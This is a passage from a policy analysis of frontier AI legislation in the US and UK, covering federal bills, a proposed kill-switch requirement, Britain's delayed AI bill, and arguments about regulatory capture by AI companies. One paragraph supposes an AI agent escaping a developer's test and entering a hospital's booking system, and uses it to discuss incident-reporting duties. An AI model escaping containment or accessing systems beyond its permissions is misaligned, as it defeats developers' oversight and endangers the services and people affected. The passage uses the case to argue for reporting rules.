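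In return, developers would face federal duties stricter than those in most states. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a licensed outside body would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework and practices were adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives the benchmark as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Outside assessment would be a real advance on SB 53, but this benchmark is vague. A company that expects its model to help cure cancer could use that benefit to justify a great deal of risk.

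Trahan changed the bill in November so that it would override only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the bill would override a state's 30-day deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state had a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

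In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making early government access compulsory. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the bill with Trump's June order, which has a longer period of 30 days but is voluntary.

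A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a year, which is large for a company with revenue of $500 million but small for one earning many billions. Warner's bill would not let the agency block a release because of its test results.

Two senators then tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring every advanced model sold in the US to have an emergency "kill switch" controlled by the company. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence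 risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill from his July proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner had told Reuters that their bill was well-intentioned but focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened (*'I'm not a doomer'*).

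The timing does not suggest that the White House accord replaced the main Senate bill. Hours before Trump and six companies signed the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had stopped and that no committee would act before the November election. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had already been divided for weeks over how far a law should go.

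The hypothesis that engagement substitutes for law fits the White House better than Congress. Trump has relied on voluntary agreements while opposing state laws and ruling out federal regulation, although the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law. Many Republicans in Congress agree with him. Representative Roger Williams told Reuters that the government should start by letting the private sector compete and grow. This is a general view about regulation, which he would probably hold even without the companies' voluntary commitments.

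Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, and Trump could veto whatever passed. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would amount to a comprehensive law. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

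### Britain's missing bill

Before it came to power, Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, was more cautious and said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

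The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to give their models to the UK's testing institute. They delayed it because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Kyle now preferred a broader bill that also covered copyright. That bill was bound to take longer because artists and technology companies were already fighting over copyright.

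The UK government's 7 September 2026 update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill would cover much more than the law Labour first promised, because human rights problems can arise from ordinary software that screens job applicants or benefit claims as well as from frontier models.

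Britain's record fits the hypothesis that engagement replaces law more closely than California's does. The government has had unusually good voluntary access to new models and has passed no law to guarantee it. But ministers reportedly delayed legislation because of concerns about Trump and investment, which they would have had even without testing agreements. The agreements probably made the delay easier to defend, because ministers could say that companies were already cooperating. Britain has not made its safety protocols law, although Warner told Reuters that they could be a template for American legislation.

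The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to a British law on AI incidents. It would require essential services and the other organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments on AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks, including reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When the Prime Minister's Office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned an amendment on government services but not the ones on AI.

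The amendments' effect will depend largely on who has to report. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test, enters a hospital's booking system and leaves without changing anything. The hospital may never notice, but the developer has a record of every step. If the amendments apply only to hospitals and other essential services, nobody would have to report this near miss. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that a reporting duty would also need companies to monitor their agents, because companies have often discovered breaches months late.

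### The case that companies have captured the process

Some critics attribute this record to regulatory capture as well as slow politics. They argue that officials depend on companies for access to models and for much of their technical knowledge. Companies help write the voluntary standards, and legislators who are short of time then copy those standards into law. The resulting rules place little burden on the leading companies, and any proposal that goes further looks extreme by comparison.

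Spending is the easiest evidence to find. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million, though that covered many subjects besides AI. These totals show how hard companies are trying, but not what the money achieved. For example, lobbying over a federal deal intensified in June 2026, but Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* said it was hard to imagine Congress reaching one.

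The sums going into elections are larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national regulation. The group's first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Legislators considering similar bills in other states have good reason to notice this, even if the group spends nothing there.

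People also move between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. In 2025, after leaving office, Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the money to charity. The British institute has also recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves do not show that anyone did a company a favour while in office, but officials who hope for a job in the industry may become reluctant to annoy it.

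AI companies can also influence policy without offering money or jobs. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried most about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily. The interviews help explain how influence might work, but they record what 17 people believed and cannot show how often it succeeded.

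The changes to SB 53 are better evidence than any of this, because readers can compare two versions of the law and see what opponents gained. The changes do not prove capture, since legislators in every field narrow bills to win votes, and some of the changes had merit. Raising the revenue threshold, for instance, spared smaller companies. That change also counts against a common version of the capture argument, in which large companies seek rules that only they can afford to follow. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies and exempts their smaller rivals.

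### What defenders of engagement reply

Defenders of engagement say that regulators cannot write sensible rules without help from companies, which is true of many technical questions. A legislator who has never seen a developer's test results would struggle to define a dangerous capability, and a badly written rule could make companies spend money on useless paperwork. But legislators can learn from a company how the tests work without letting the company decide whether to make them compulsory. They can also ask people who have left the industry, or a government institute that has tested the models itself.

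Defenders also point out that the companies do not act as a bloc. Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups representing much of the industry opposed it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation put Anthropic on the opposite side from Leading the Future. These disagreements give legislators more than one source of expert advice and make it harder for any company to present its own interests as the industry's view.

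Companies also lose political fights. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it. The industry has tried for more than a year, without success, to get Congress to override state laws. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a Republican primary, four months after the White House attacked his bill. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Polling like this gives politicians a reason to defy the industry.

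Some companies have asked for rules that would bind them. Anthropic proposed a transparency law in 2025, and on 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. These requests deserve some credit, because a company bound by a statute can't quietly drop a promise when a competitor catches up. But they can also be self-serving. CSIS ranks Anthropic's proposal among the lightest of the nine texts it compared, and was surprised that the proposal left out protection of model weights.

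OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal framework by June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that do not yet exist. A company risks little by asking for requirements that nobody can apply yet. The lack of methods is also a problem for any law on audits, including Illinois's. At the December panel, Schruers similarly said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

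Trahan's revised bill is a good test of how sincere these requests are, because it leaves stricter state laws in place. A company that mainly wants to escape those laws has little reason to support it. If OpenAI or Anthropic backed the bill, and kept backing it when trade groups tried to remove the audits, it would be much harder to dismiss their calls for regulation as a way to avoid strict rules.
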